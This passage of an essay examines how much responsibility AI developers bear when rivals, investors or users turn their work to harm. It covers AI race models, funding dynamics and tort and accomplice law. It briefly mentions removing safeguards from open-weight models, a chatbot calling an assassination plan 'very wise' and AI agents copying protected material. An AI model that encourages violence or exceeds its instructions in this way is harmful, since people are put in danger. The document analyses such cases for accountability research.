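The score of 1/5 comes from the version of Chockler and Halpern's measure that counts models the attacker never used. If we only suppose those models hadn't worked, the score is 1.

Doing and allowing harm are hardest to tell apart in the fraud case. The developer acted when it built the model and put it on sale, but its failure to spot the false accounts is an omission. Someone who focuses on the omission will compare the developer to a homeowner who didn't lock the door, while someone who focuses on the sale will say the developer created what the thief wanted. Both descriptions are accurate, so classifying the developer's conduct as doing or allowing harm can't settle how much care it owed.

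The voluntary intervention principle handles these cases worst, because it treats a company that checks its customers much like one that knowingly keeps serving a customer who is planning an attack, provided the company isn't working with that customer. A seller's ability to cut off a customer should matter a lot. An open developer deliberately gives up that ability when it releases a model, so it can't use its lack of control as an excuse. It needs a stronger case before it releases the model, because it won't have another chance to prevent misuse.

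Of the three developers, the one a rival defrauded has the clearest complaint of the kind Bazargan-Forward describes. A developer that releases its weights for any purpose has a weaker complaint, unless it rejected harmful uses in some other way.

Firm A's responsibility for Firm B's copy depends largely on what Firm A did once it knew about the danger. If it investigated promptly, closed the fraudulent accounts and strengthened its defences before launching a more powerful model, it would bear little responsibility if Firm B still built an unsafe copy. It would bear much more if it had known for months that Firm B was copying its model and had delayed identity checks to avoid losing customers.

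## Is a company responsible for the rivals and the money its success attracts?

Suppose Firm B copies nothing from Firm A. Its managers see millions of people start using Firm A's new product and decide to build a similar one as fast as they can. They still have to find the method, the staff and the chips themselves, so Firm A has given them only a reason to act.

Bazargan-Forward calls this motivating, and leaves open whether it differs morally from supplying the means. One difference is that a person can always decide a reason isn't good enough. Firm B's managers could have seen Firm A's success and carried on as before, whereas a burglar who can't reach the window needs a ladder however much he wants to get in. Motives are also easier to replace, because some other company's success might have impressed Firm B just as much.

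But some people have the means and lack only the motive. If a man owns a ladder and has never thought of burglary, telling him that the house next door is full of cash contributes more to a burglary than offering him a second ladder. Whether giving someone a motive or giving them the means matters more depends on which one they lacked.

### Incitement, provocation and example

An inciter wants someone to do wrong and urges them to. Stringer came close to this when he told Omar about a murder, hoping Omar would take revenge, and Blomberg thought Stringer fully to blame. Companies rarely want more rivals, let alone careless ones, so incitement is a poor comparison for most of what they do. Even a company that gains from someone's wrongdoing hasn't necessarily encouraged it. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. A judge dismissed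 the case in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

A person can provoke harm without wanting it. A man who taunts a violent drunk shares the blame if the drunk hits a bystander, because the man could see that something like this might happen and had no good reason to risk it.

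A person can set an example without addressing anybody. If a mountaineer climbs a dangerous face and others die trying to repeat the climb, few people blame her unless she made it sound easy. Most successful products set an example in this way. However, the mountaineer's imitators mainly endanger themselves, while a careless AI company that imitates Firm A endangers people who never chose to take part. Firm A therefore has more reason than the mountaineer to think about who will follow it.

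### OpenAI and the fear of Google

OpenAI began partly as a response to DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014. The founders' emails became public through a lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk later brought against the company. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is in *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of the court documents. The Decoder reported that by February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk was writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

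Altman reasoned much like Glover's scientist, who took a weapons job because someone else would otherwise take it. But the scientist filled an existing job, while Altman and Musk created a second project alongside Google's. Even if Google was certain to build powerful AI, it might not have had a well-funded competitor without them.

DeepMind bears little responsibility for the creation of its competitor OpenAI. It could hardly have expected its impressive progress to frighten people into founding another laboratory. It also seems to have opposed the project. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to try to kill OpenAI by making large counteroffers to everyone joining it.

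It is also unclear whether DeepMind's lead was necessary to draw Musk into the race. In a discussion of the emails, one reader argued that Musk had dramatically intensified a race in which DeepMind previously had no real competition. Another replied that people like Musk want to do the most important thing themselves, and that he would probably have found some other fault with whoever was ahead.

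OpenAI could foresee its influence more easily, because it was trying to attract attention. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk said the laboratory needed a significant result within six to nine months, so that talented people around the world would "sit up and take notice". OpenAI's founders had justified it as an alternative to Google, but it also helped produce two more competitors. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023.

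### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Altman described it as an early demo with many limitations. Willison (2026) recalls that Forbes later reported the company had nearly decided not to release it. OpenAI therefore seems not to have foreseen how strongly people would react.

Google already understood how ChatGPT worked. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT's model, in 2017. Google also had its own conversational model, LaMDA, but had given the public very little access to it. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". A month later the Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI, and in February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard.

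Google already had the means to build a similar product, so OpenAI's launch gave it almost no technical help. The launch still changed what Google did, because it made delay look more dangerous to Google's business than release.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, did more than set an example. When it added a chatbot to its search engine that February, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Nadella presumably didn't want Google to be careless, but someone who tries to make a rival hurry can't claim that the hurry was unforeseeable.

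Anthropic had made a different choice. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. When it released Claude in March 2023, it explained that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had shrunk. If Anthropic had released Claude first, it might have been the company that alarmed Google.

Anthropic's restraint delayed the rush by a few months at most, because OpenAI started it anyway. Anyone who only compares outcomes will therefore give Anthropic little credit. On Barry's view, it matters more that Anthropic wasn't among the companies that actually set off the rush.

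The same thing has happened since with different companies in each role. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with a comparable one, R1, in January 2025. Altman responded that having a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence that one company's success changed another's timetable.

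That December, after Google released a strong new model, Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red of his own, telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within days, but said the code red wasn't why it came out that week. This episode is weaker evidence, because a company can turn its attention to a rival without releasing anything sooner.

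### Can a warning inspire people to build AI?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. Yudkowsky is a writer who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Altman said Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

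Altman had an interest in saying this, since a critic who helped start the race is easier to dismiss. He was also describing two kinds of help, warnings and an introduction to an investor. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became one of its first investors. That introduction helped the company get money, so it was closer to supplying the means than a warning is.

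Warnings about AI can still motivate people to build it. Someone who says that AI could become powerful enough to destroy humanity also implies that it could make whoever controls it extraordinarily powerful. Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of such systems. They concluded that the wrong people might build one first, which gave them a reason to start building, though they could have concluded that nobody should.

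A warning can therefore meet Bazargan-Forward's conditions, but the person who gives it usually bears little responsibility. A listener who hears that something is deadly and decides to build it is acting against the warning. The warner has clearly rejected the harmful goal and has a good reason to speak, because people need to know about a danger to protect themselves from it.

This defence is weaker for someone who adds that responsible people must build the technology before irresponsible ones do. They are recommending a race and giving every listener who considers themselves responsible a reason to enter it. The audience also matters, because telling a room of wealthy founders that AI will decide the future is more likely to lead to a new company than telling a parliamentary committee.

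### When do rivals make a race more dangerous?

If Firm A's success attracts more competitors, the harm depends partly on how competition affects everyone's caution. Economists and other researchers have studied this with simplified models, whose conclusions differ because they are based on different assumptions about who can cause a disaster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.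 At *e* = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*) for *n* teams, or zero if that would be negative. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
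| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams increase the risk of disaster here because a team's lack of caution matters only if that team wins. As each team's chance of winning falls, it has less to lose by taking risks. Information also increases the risk because teams may discover that the race is close. When everyone knows everything and *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

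Halving the enmity between teams cuts the 42% risk in the table to 23%. Adding teams lowers the risk instead of raising it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

A product launch shows rivals how far a company has got, so on this model Firm A could make the race more dangerous just by revealing that Firm B was close behind.

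Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two competing states, the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to, and the size of its advantage depends on decisiveness, *m*. A state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)). A lead of 0.2 gives it a 55% chance when *m* is 1 and 98% when *m* is 20.

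When everyone's capabilities are revealed, states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut corners to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners gains less, and public knowledge makes the race safer. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching among many ideas. A launch would therefore be more worrying if companies were competing mainly to scale up a method they all knew.

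Some information about rivals is reassuring. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Musk took the opposite approach in 2016, telling his colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Overestimating competitors may help a company win a race, but it also makes unnecessary races more likely.

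Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two is the worst number of competitors. In his model, every firm ends up with a product and chooses how much to restrain it. Less restraint makes the product stronger but may cross an unknown threshold, and if any firm crosses it, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A lone firm would stay at a completely safe level because it has nobody to beat.

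In an example where danger rises steadily as restraint falls, Polborn gives the chance of catastrophe for *N* firms as

1 / (1 + [*N*²/(*N* − 1)] × [(1 + *V*/*N*)/(α*V*)])

*V* is the value of winning compared with avoiding a catastrophe, and α measures how much a stronger product improves a firm's chances. Suppose *V* is 0.1 and α is 30, so that a firm whose product is 5% stronger than its only rival's wins 81% of the time. The middle column below comes from the formula, which only ensures that no firm would gain by being slightly more reckless. With more than two firms, a firm can sometimes gain by being much more reckless, and the last column allows for that.

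| Number of firms | Polborn's formula | Allowing for large changes too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 42% |
| 5 | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 21% | 34% |

The risk falls more slowly in the last column, but it is still highest with two firms. In Polborn's model, a firm can cause a catastrophe whether it wins or loses. With more rivals, a little extra recklessness is less likely to win the contest, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the firm that causes it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winning team can cause a disaster, so the fear of causing one weakens as more teams join.

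Firm A may still do harm by attracting a third competitor. These figures are for the least reckless outcome that firms could settle on, and Polborn points out that an outcome in which every firm abandons restraint is always stable too. The figures also assume that no new firm is keener to win than the existing ones. In Polborn's model, the keenest firm sets the level of risk for all of them. If a third firm values winning twice as much as the first two, the chance of catastrophe rises from 42% to about 56%. The kind of company that Firm A's success attracts can therefore matter more than the number of companies.

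*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of companies. It models the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research. If adding companies leaves the industry's total danger at a given pace unchanged, each company races harder because it causes a smaller share of that danger. If each new company adds its own danger, companies may each slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

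Gan chose the 18 months as a starting assumption and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would produce that figure. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how fast real companies would go without rivals. Its result about acting alone is more useful for Firm A. If one company slows down, the others slow only partway, which achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

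*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence. Participants played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Google's reaction to ChatGPT fits this pattern. But a company, unlike the players, has to consider customers, regulators and its reputation. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, liability and the benefits of having a reliable product can stop competition from reducing safety.

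### How one company's success changes what investors fund

Suppose an investment fund can buy a fifth of Firm B for $100 million. The fund thinks Firm B will be worth $5 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so success would make the stake worth $1 billion. The fund puts the chance of success at 8%, which makes the stake worth $80 million on average, so it declines. Then Firm A reports that its revenue has tripled. The fund raises its estimate of Firm B's chances to 12%, values the stake at $120 million and invests, although Firm B hasn't changed.

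High valuations can spread in the same way. An investor who sees Firm A valued at fifty times its revenue may accept a similar multiple for Firm B, which can then raise more money by selling the same percentage stake.

A company's results can also change how much money it seeks. In July 2017, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, predicted that the company's need for funding would grow in step with its results. The next month, OpenAI's AI beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and Elon Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the laboratory's next step. According to OpenAI, six weeks of negotiation over a for-profit company followed.

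But success can also make investors less willing to fund rivals, if they think the leader has already won. In an October 2022 email that Willison reproduces, Altman told OpenAI's board that one of the company's moves would make it harder for new efforts to get funded. ChatGPT came out two months later, and investors put more money into its competitors.

### Funders who worried about safety

People who feared AI also provided some of the early money. Musk invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and said in 2014 that he had wanted to keep an eye on what was happening in AI. He later gave about $38 million to OpenAI. At the trial in 2026, he complained that OpenAI had used this "essentially free funding" to create an $800 billion for-profit company (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). His regret is mainly about who benefited, and he founded another AI company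 despite it.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has given a lot of money to research on AI risk, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He hoped that investors who cared about safety could influence such companies from the inside. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor that this approach had failed.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which included a seat on OpenAI's board, rather than from the money.

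These funders are more closely connected to what the companies did than a firm whose success attracts investors. They chose the recipient and supplied resources directly, so they enabled its work in the ordinary sense. If other investors would have provided the money anyway, it did little to speed up AI, but it probably also bought little influence. A funder had real influence if the company couldn't have raised the money elsewhere, but then the funder also had real responsibility for the company's progress. This criticism applies more to Tallinn and Musk, who backed DeepMind when few investors took it seriously, than to someone who buys a few shares in a giant AI company today.

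### New money and money that changes hands

The amounts have grown enormously. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and Anthropic raised $30 billion. Early that year, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors they planned to spend roughly $500 billion between them in 2026, much of it on data centres and chips. In October Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

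These figures can't simply be added together, because the same money may appear more than once and some of it never reaches an AI developer. What $10 billion does for Firm B depends on where it comes from and who receives it:

| What the investor does | Is it new money for AI? | What does Firm B gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells government bonds and buys new shares in Firm B | Yes | $10 billion |
| Sells shares in a more careful laboratory and buys new shares in Firm B | Mostly not | $10 billion |
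| Buys existing shares from Firm B's staff | Not directly | Nothing directly, though a high price helps it recruit and raise money later |
| Makes chips, and buys new shares in Firm B, which spends the money on those chips | Only partly, because the cash returns to the investor | Chips |

Several real deals fit this table. In November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Adding the two figures would wrongly suggest $45 billion of new support for AI. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its administrators sold its stake in Anthropic for more than $1.3 billion in 2024. That money went to FTX's creditors, and none of it to Anthropic.

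Anthropic's share offering can combine both kinds of transaction. Money paid for newly issued shares goes to the company, while money paid for shares sold by early investors or employees goes to the sellers, who may then put it into other AI companies or into something unrelated. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so some of the gains could fund work on AI safety. Moving existing money from careful companies to careless ones can still make the world more dangerous. Gan cites 2026 work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

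It is very hard to show that one company's success caused investors to fund another. Better technology increases every company's revenue, so valuations would rise together even if investors in one company paid no attention to the others. Amazon, for example, had put $8 billion into Anthropic before it invested in OpenAI. Anthropic's growth may have convinced Amazon that AI companies were a good investment, or Amazon may have wanted both as customers for its data centres.

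Surprises offer slightly better evidence, because fewer other things change at the same time. On 27 January 2025, as DeepSeek's R1 became popular, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. Over the next few weeks, however, the largest technology companies kept or increased their spending plans. DeepSeek's success seemed to reduce enthusiasm for AI as measured by Nvidia's market value, but not as measured by these spending plans, and one case can't establish which effect is usually stronger.

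The evidence is too weak to show how much of Firm B's funding Firm A is responsible for, but the amount is probably small in most cases. Investors choose what to fund, and Firm A usually gains nothing when they choose a competitor. Firm A is more responsible if it encourages such investments. An executive who tells investors that any company in the field could soon be worth a trillion dollars can expect some of them to look for a cheaper competitor to fund. A company that only reports its revenue accurately has done much less, and the law requires it to keep reporting once it sells shares to the public.

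## How does the law divide liability between the enabler and the user?

A hospital that loses £10 million in an attack can sue the attacker, but the attacker may be abroad, anonymous or penniless. Its lawyers would therefore look for an enabler who can pay. In the United States and England, they have two main claims against an enabler. They can argue that it was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care and harm resulted, or that it aided and abetted the attack, meaning that it knowingly helped. Negligence is usually the easier claim to bring against a company like Firm A, because an enabler can be negligent without knowing that anyone plans an attack.

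### Negligence and the later wrongdoer

The hospital has to show that Firm A owed it a duty to be careful, that Firm A was careless, and that the carelessness caused the loss. Firm A would reply that the attacker caused the loss. This reply would normally succeed under the voluntary intervention principle. But modern American courts mostly follow a rule from the *Restatement of Torts*, published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under this rule, if a person's act was careless partly because someone else might commit a wrong, that wrong doesn't relieve the careless person of liability, even if it is a deliberate crime.

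If a security guard forgets to lock a jeweller's shop and a burglar walks in, it would be absurd for the burglar's free choice to excuse the guard, whose job was to keep burglars out. The rule also has limits. If the father in Kadish's example was careless only about his son's driving, he wouldn't be liable if the son drove well but used the car to carry stolen televisions.

The father's conduct is a typical case of negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to a person you know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. A company that keeps selling access to a customer its own staff have flagged as a probable hacker is in much the same position. But entrustment requires a particular recipient whom the supplier has reason to distrust, so it fits poorly when a company puts a model's weights online for everyone. In that case, the hospital would have to rely on the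 general law of negligence.

California's Supreme Court decided a case much like Bazargan-Forward's bulldozer example. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), workers had left a bulldozer unlocked, and some drunk young men started it and couldn't stop it. It ran downhill into people's homes. The court held that a jury could find the owners liable. A year earlier, the court had refused to hold a woman liable for an injury caused by a thief who took her car after she left the key in the ignition. The judges thought the bulldozer was different because it attracts curious people who can't drive it and does far more damage out of control. By that reasoning, developers of the most powerful models are more likely to be held liable than developers of ordinary software.

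But a company can sell a dangerous product without being negligent. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people should take a precaution when it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose identity checks would cut the yearly chance of a £100 million attack from 3% to 1%, preventing £2 million of expected damage a year. A company that skipped them would be negligent if they cost £1 million a year, but not if they cost £5 million. In the second case, the hospital would get nothing from the company in negligence, however much it had suffered.

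Replaceability can defeat a legal claim entirely, even where it would only reduce moral blame. The hospital usually has to show that it would more likely than not have escaped the harm if Firm A had been careful. Firm A was less to blame on Lepora and Goodin's account when it thought there was a 70% chance that someone else would supply the method in time. A court that applied the usual test strictly would reject the whole claim, because the paper was only 30% likely to have been necessary. If the paper had been 60% likely to have been necessary, the hospital could have recovered everything. Judges sometimes relax the test, for example when two fires merge and either would have burned down the house, but a claimant can't count on it.

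When several parties are liable, the court also has to decide who pays. Suppose a jury assigns 70% of the responsibility for the hospital's £10 million loss to the attacker, 20% to Firm B and 10% to Firm A, and the attacker has no money. If liability is several, each party owes only its own share and the hospital collects £3 million. If it is joint and several, the hospital can collect the full £10 million from either company, which then has to try to recover the rest from the others. Firm A could therefore end up paying £1 million or £10 million for the same conduct, depending on which rule applies, and American states differ on this.

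### Knowing help

Aiding and abetting covers fewer enablers than negligence does, because it requires both knowledge and substantial assistance. The US Supreme Court has narrowed it further in three recent cases.

In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the family of a man killed by a member of ISIS in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter and other social media companies. ISIS had used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and the family said the companies knew this and failed to remove the accounts. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The judges unanimously found no such participation. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) told clients that courts must weigh knowledge and assistance together, so weaker evidence of one requires stronger evidence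 of the other.

Mexico's case against seven American gun manufacturers failed in 2025. A federal law protects gun companies from most suits over the criminal misuse of their products, so Mexico had to argue that the manufacturers had aided dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers for Mexican drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. Kagan accepted that the manufacturers know some dealers sell illegally. But the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico hadn't identified the dealers who broke the law. Kagan wrote that failing to stop someone else's crime rarely counts as aiding it. An ordinary merchant who knows that a fraction of customers will misuse a product isn't their accomplice unless the merchant does something to promote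 the crime.

Kagan contrasted this with a 1943 case about Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year, but Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him special discounts on his largest orders, used high-pressure sales methods, and continued after the authorities warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

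*Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, starts from the concern that companies have no incentive to reduce harm to others if the activity that causes it is profitable. Making them pay for the harm would give them one, but aiding and abetting liability is a poor way to do this because it treats the company as a participant in the crime, when the complaint is usually that it didn't take enough care.

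The Court went further in Cox v. Sony, decided on 25 March 2026. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving customers whom copyright owners had repeatedly reported for downloading music illegally, and a jury had ordered it to pay $1 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court ruled that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended the infringement. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Knowing that a particular customer will infringe isn't enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox wasn't liable but thought the majority had limited the law without a good explanation.

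English criminal law also requires intention, but very little help can be enough to make someone liable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an English appeal judgment that gave the example of a husband who answers "oh goody" when another man says he is going to kill the husband's wife. That encouragement could make the husband an accessory to the murder. Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill the Queen with a crossbow in 2021 after a chatbot called his plan "very wise". A human friend who said this would probably have been guilty, but a chatbot can't legally have a guilty mind, and the judge didn't focus on the liability of the company behind it.

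### What this means for an AI provider

A company that sells a general-purpose model to everyone on the same terms doesn't become an accomplice merely because it knows some customers will misuse the model. It would face a much greater risk of liability if it behaved like Direct Sales, for example by giving a customer extra capacity and a discount after its own investigators reported that the customer was hacking hospitals.

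These rulings don't protect the company from a negligence claim. A statute blocked such claims against the gun manufacturers, but American AI developers have no equivalent. Cox v. Sony is about copyright, so it doesn't determine who pays when a model helps someone attack a hospital.

An AI provider is also less passive than Twitter was, and more like a locksmith who opens a door for a burglar. If its model writes an attack program, a court could reasonably treat this as active assistance, but the victims would still have to prove what the company knew and intended.

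Even in copyright, an AI provider might be more exposed to liability than Cox was. Under a separate rule, a company can be liable if it profits directly from infringement it has the right and ability to stop. An appeals court had cleared Cox of this because customers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. Many AI companies charge by the amount of text a model processes, so they earn more with each request, including illegal ones.

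### Rules for people who modify a model

Regulators can impose duties before anyone is hurt, but they must then choose which developers bear them. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, who must document their models and, if a model poses systemic risks, evaluate it and protect it from theft. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that, under the Act, modifying a model can create a new one. The person who modifies it could then become a provider too, though EU officials expected this to happen very rarely.

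Under a rough test in guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 calculations, the threshold is 10^25. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the test doesn't cover some of the most dangerous changes. Firm B, which trained its own model, would be a provider if it sold the model in Europe. Firm A would have no duties under the Act for publishing a training method.

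Williams and colleagues compare three ways to close such gaps. Regulators could impose duties on the people who modify models, such as testing for new dangerous capabilities. These people create the extra risk, but they are numerous and may know little about the original model. Regulators could instead make the original developer limit what others can change, although no developer can predict every modification, and some might forbid useful ones out of caution. Or governments could rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary negligence law. Williams and colleagues expect that duties on original developers will be necessary, with narrower rules for others if those others can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. For open-weight models, the developers' duties have to take effect before release.

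The AI Act doesn't entitle victims to compensation, but a new EU directive on defective products does, for products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and claimants have to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. A company whose model was defective couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, because a manufacturer remains fully liable even when someone else's act contributed to the damage. Only individuals can claim, so injured patients could sue but the hospital couldn't recover its own losses. The directive also exempts free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

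### Tracing blame through an AI system

Finding a responsible person can be even harder when an AI agent itself chooses the harmful act. *Operational Agency* gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several others, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave a lawful instruction and didn't supervise them, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool.

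The proposal would have courts use the system's design as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would infer intent from what the system pursued, foresight from what it could predict, and care from its safety features. A diagram of who influenced what would then connect the harm to the developer, the person who adapted the model, the company that deployed it and the user. This could help when a company has kept good records. But a model may be able to predict a harm that its developer never thought of, and an attacker who runs an open model at home is unlikely to keep records.

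Other proposals would remove the need to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things have to pay for the damage even if they were careful, and Weil thinks AI developers should too. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model law that would apply this rule to catastrophic harm. Another of its drafts would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else had altered it substantially and unforeseeably. The removal of safeguards from open-weight models is now widely expected, so a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable.

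Ramakrishnan co-wrote a Lawfare article arguing that the threat of large judgments can push companies towards safer practices, but warns in a later article that liability alone is inadequate. The threat of lawsuits can also discourage companies from investigating and disclosing risks, which is perverse when society relies on them to find those risks. This is a strong objection to negligence, where a company's own research can become the best evidence against it. It is weaker against strict liability, because a company that has to pay either way gains by finding the problem first.

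A more basic limit is that a company can't pay more than it has. If an accident caused £500 billion of damage and the developer had £50 billion, the victims would get a tenth of their losses, and the developer would have only a tenth of the incentive to prevent the accident. Anthropic acknowledged in a November 2026 filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

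### The California lawsuit and the bills in Congress

That filing is among the evidence in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) filed the complaint in San Francisco on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, and they rely heavily on the executives' own warnings.

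The plaintiffs argue that the development is itself unlawful, so they don't need to trace an injury through a rival or a user. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they object to practices including building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The complaint, as quoted in Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), also rejects the idea that a company may treat its own unsafe products as inevitable. Suing all five defendants together weakens the defence that "someone else would have done it", since an order would bind them all, though it wouldn't bind a Chinese company.

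The suit faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs can use this California law only if they have lost money or property, which the nonprofits may find hard to show. However, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending its resources to counter a threat to its mission. To prove that a practice is unlawful, the nonprofits also have to identify another law that it breaks. A day after the suit began, no court had ruled on it and no defendant had filed a response.

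The SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in Congress on 4 December, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). It would also let the government fine developers that break its rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stronger rules.

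Fines wouldn't compensate the hospital. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a separate proposal that was also only a draft, would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them.

### The UN's three grades

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, aren't legally binding. They are useful here because they distinguish degrees of involvement that courts often run together:

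- A company that causes harm should stop, and should provide a remedy.
- A company that contributes to harm should end its contribution, use its influence over the others involved, and help provide a remedy.
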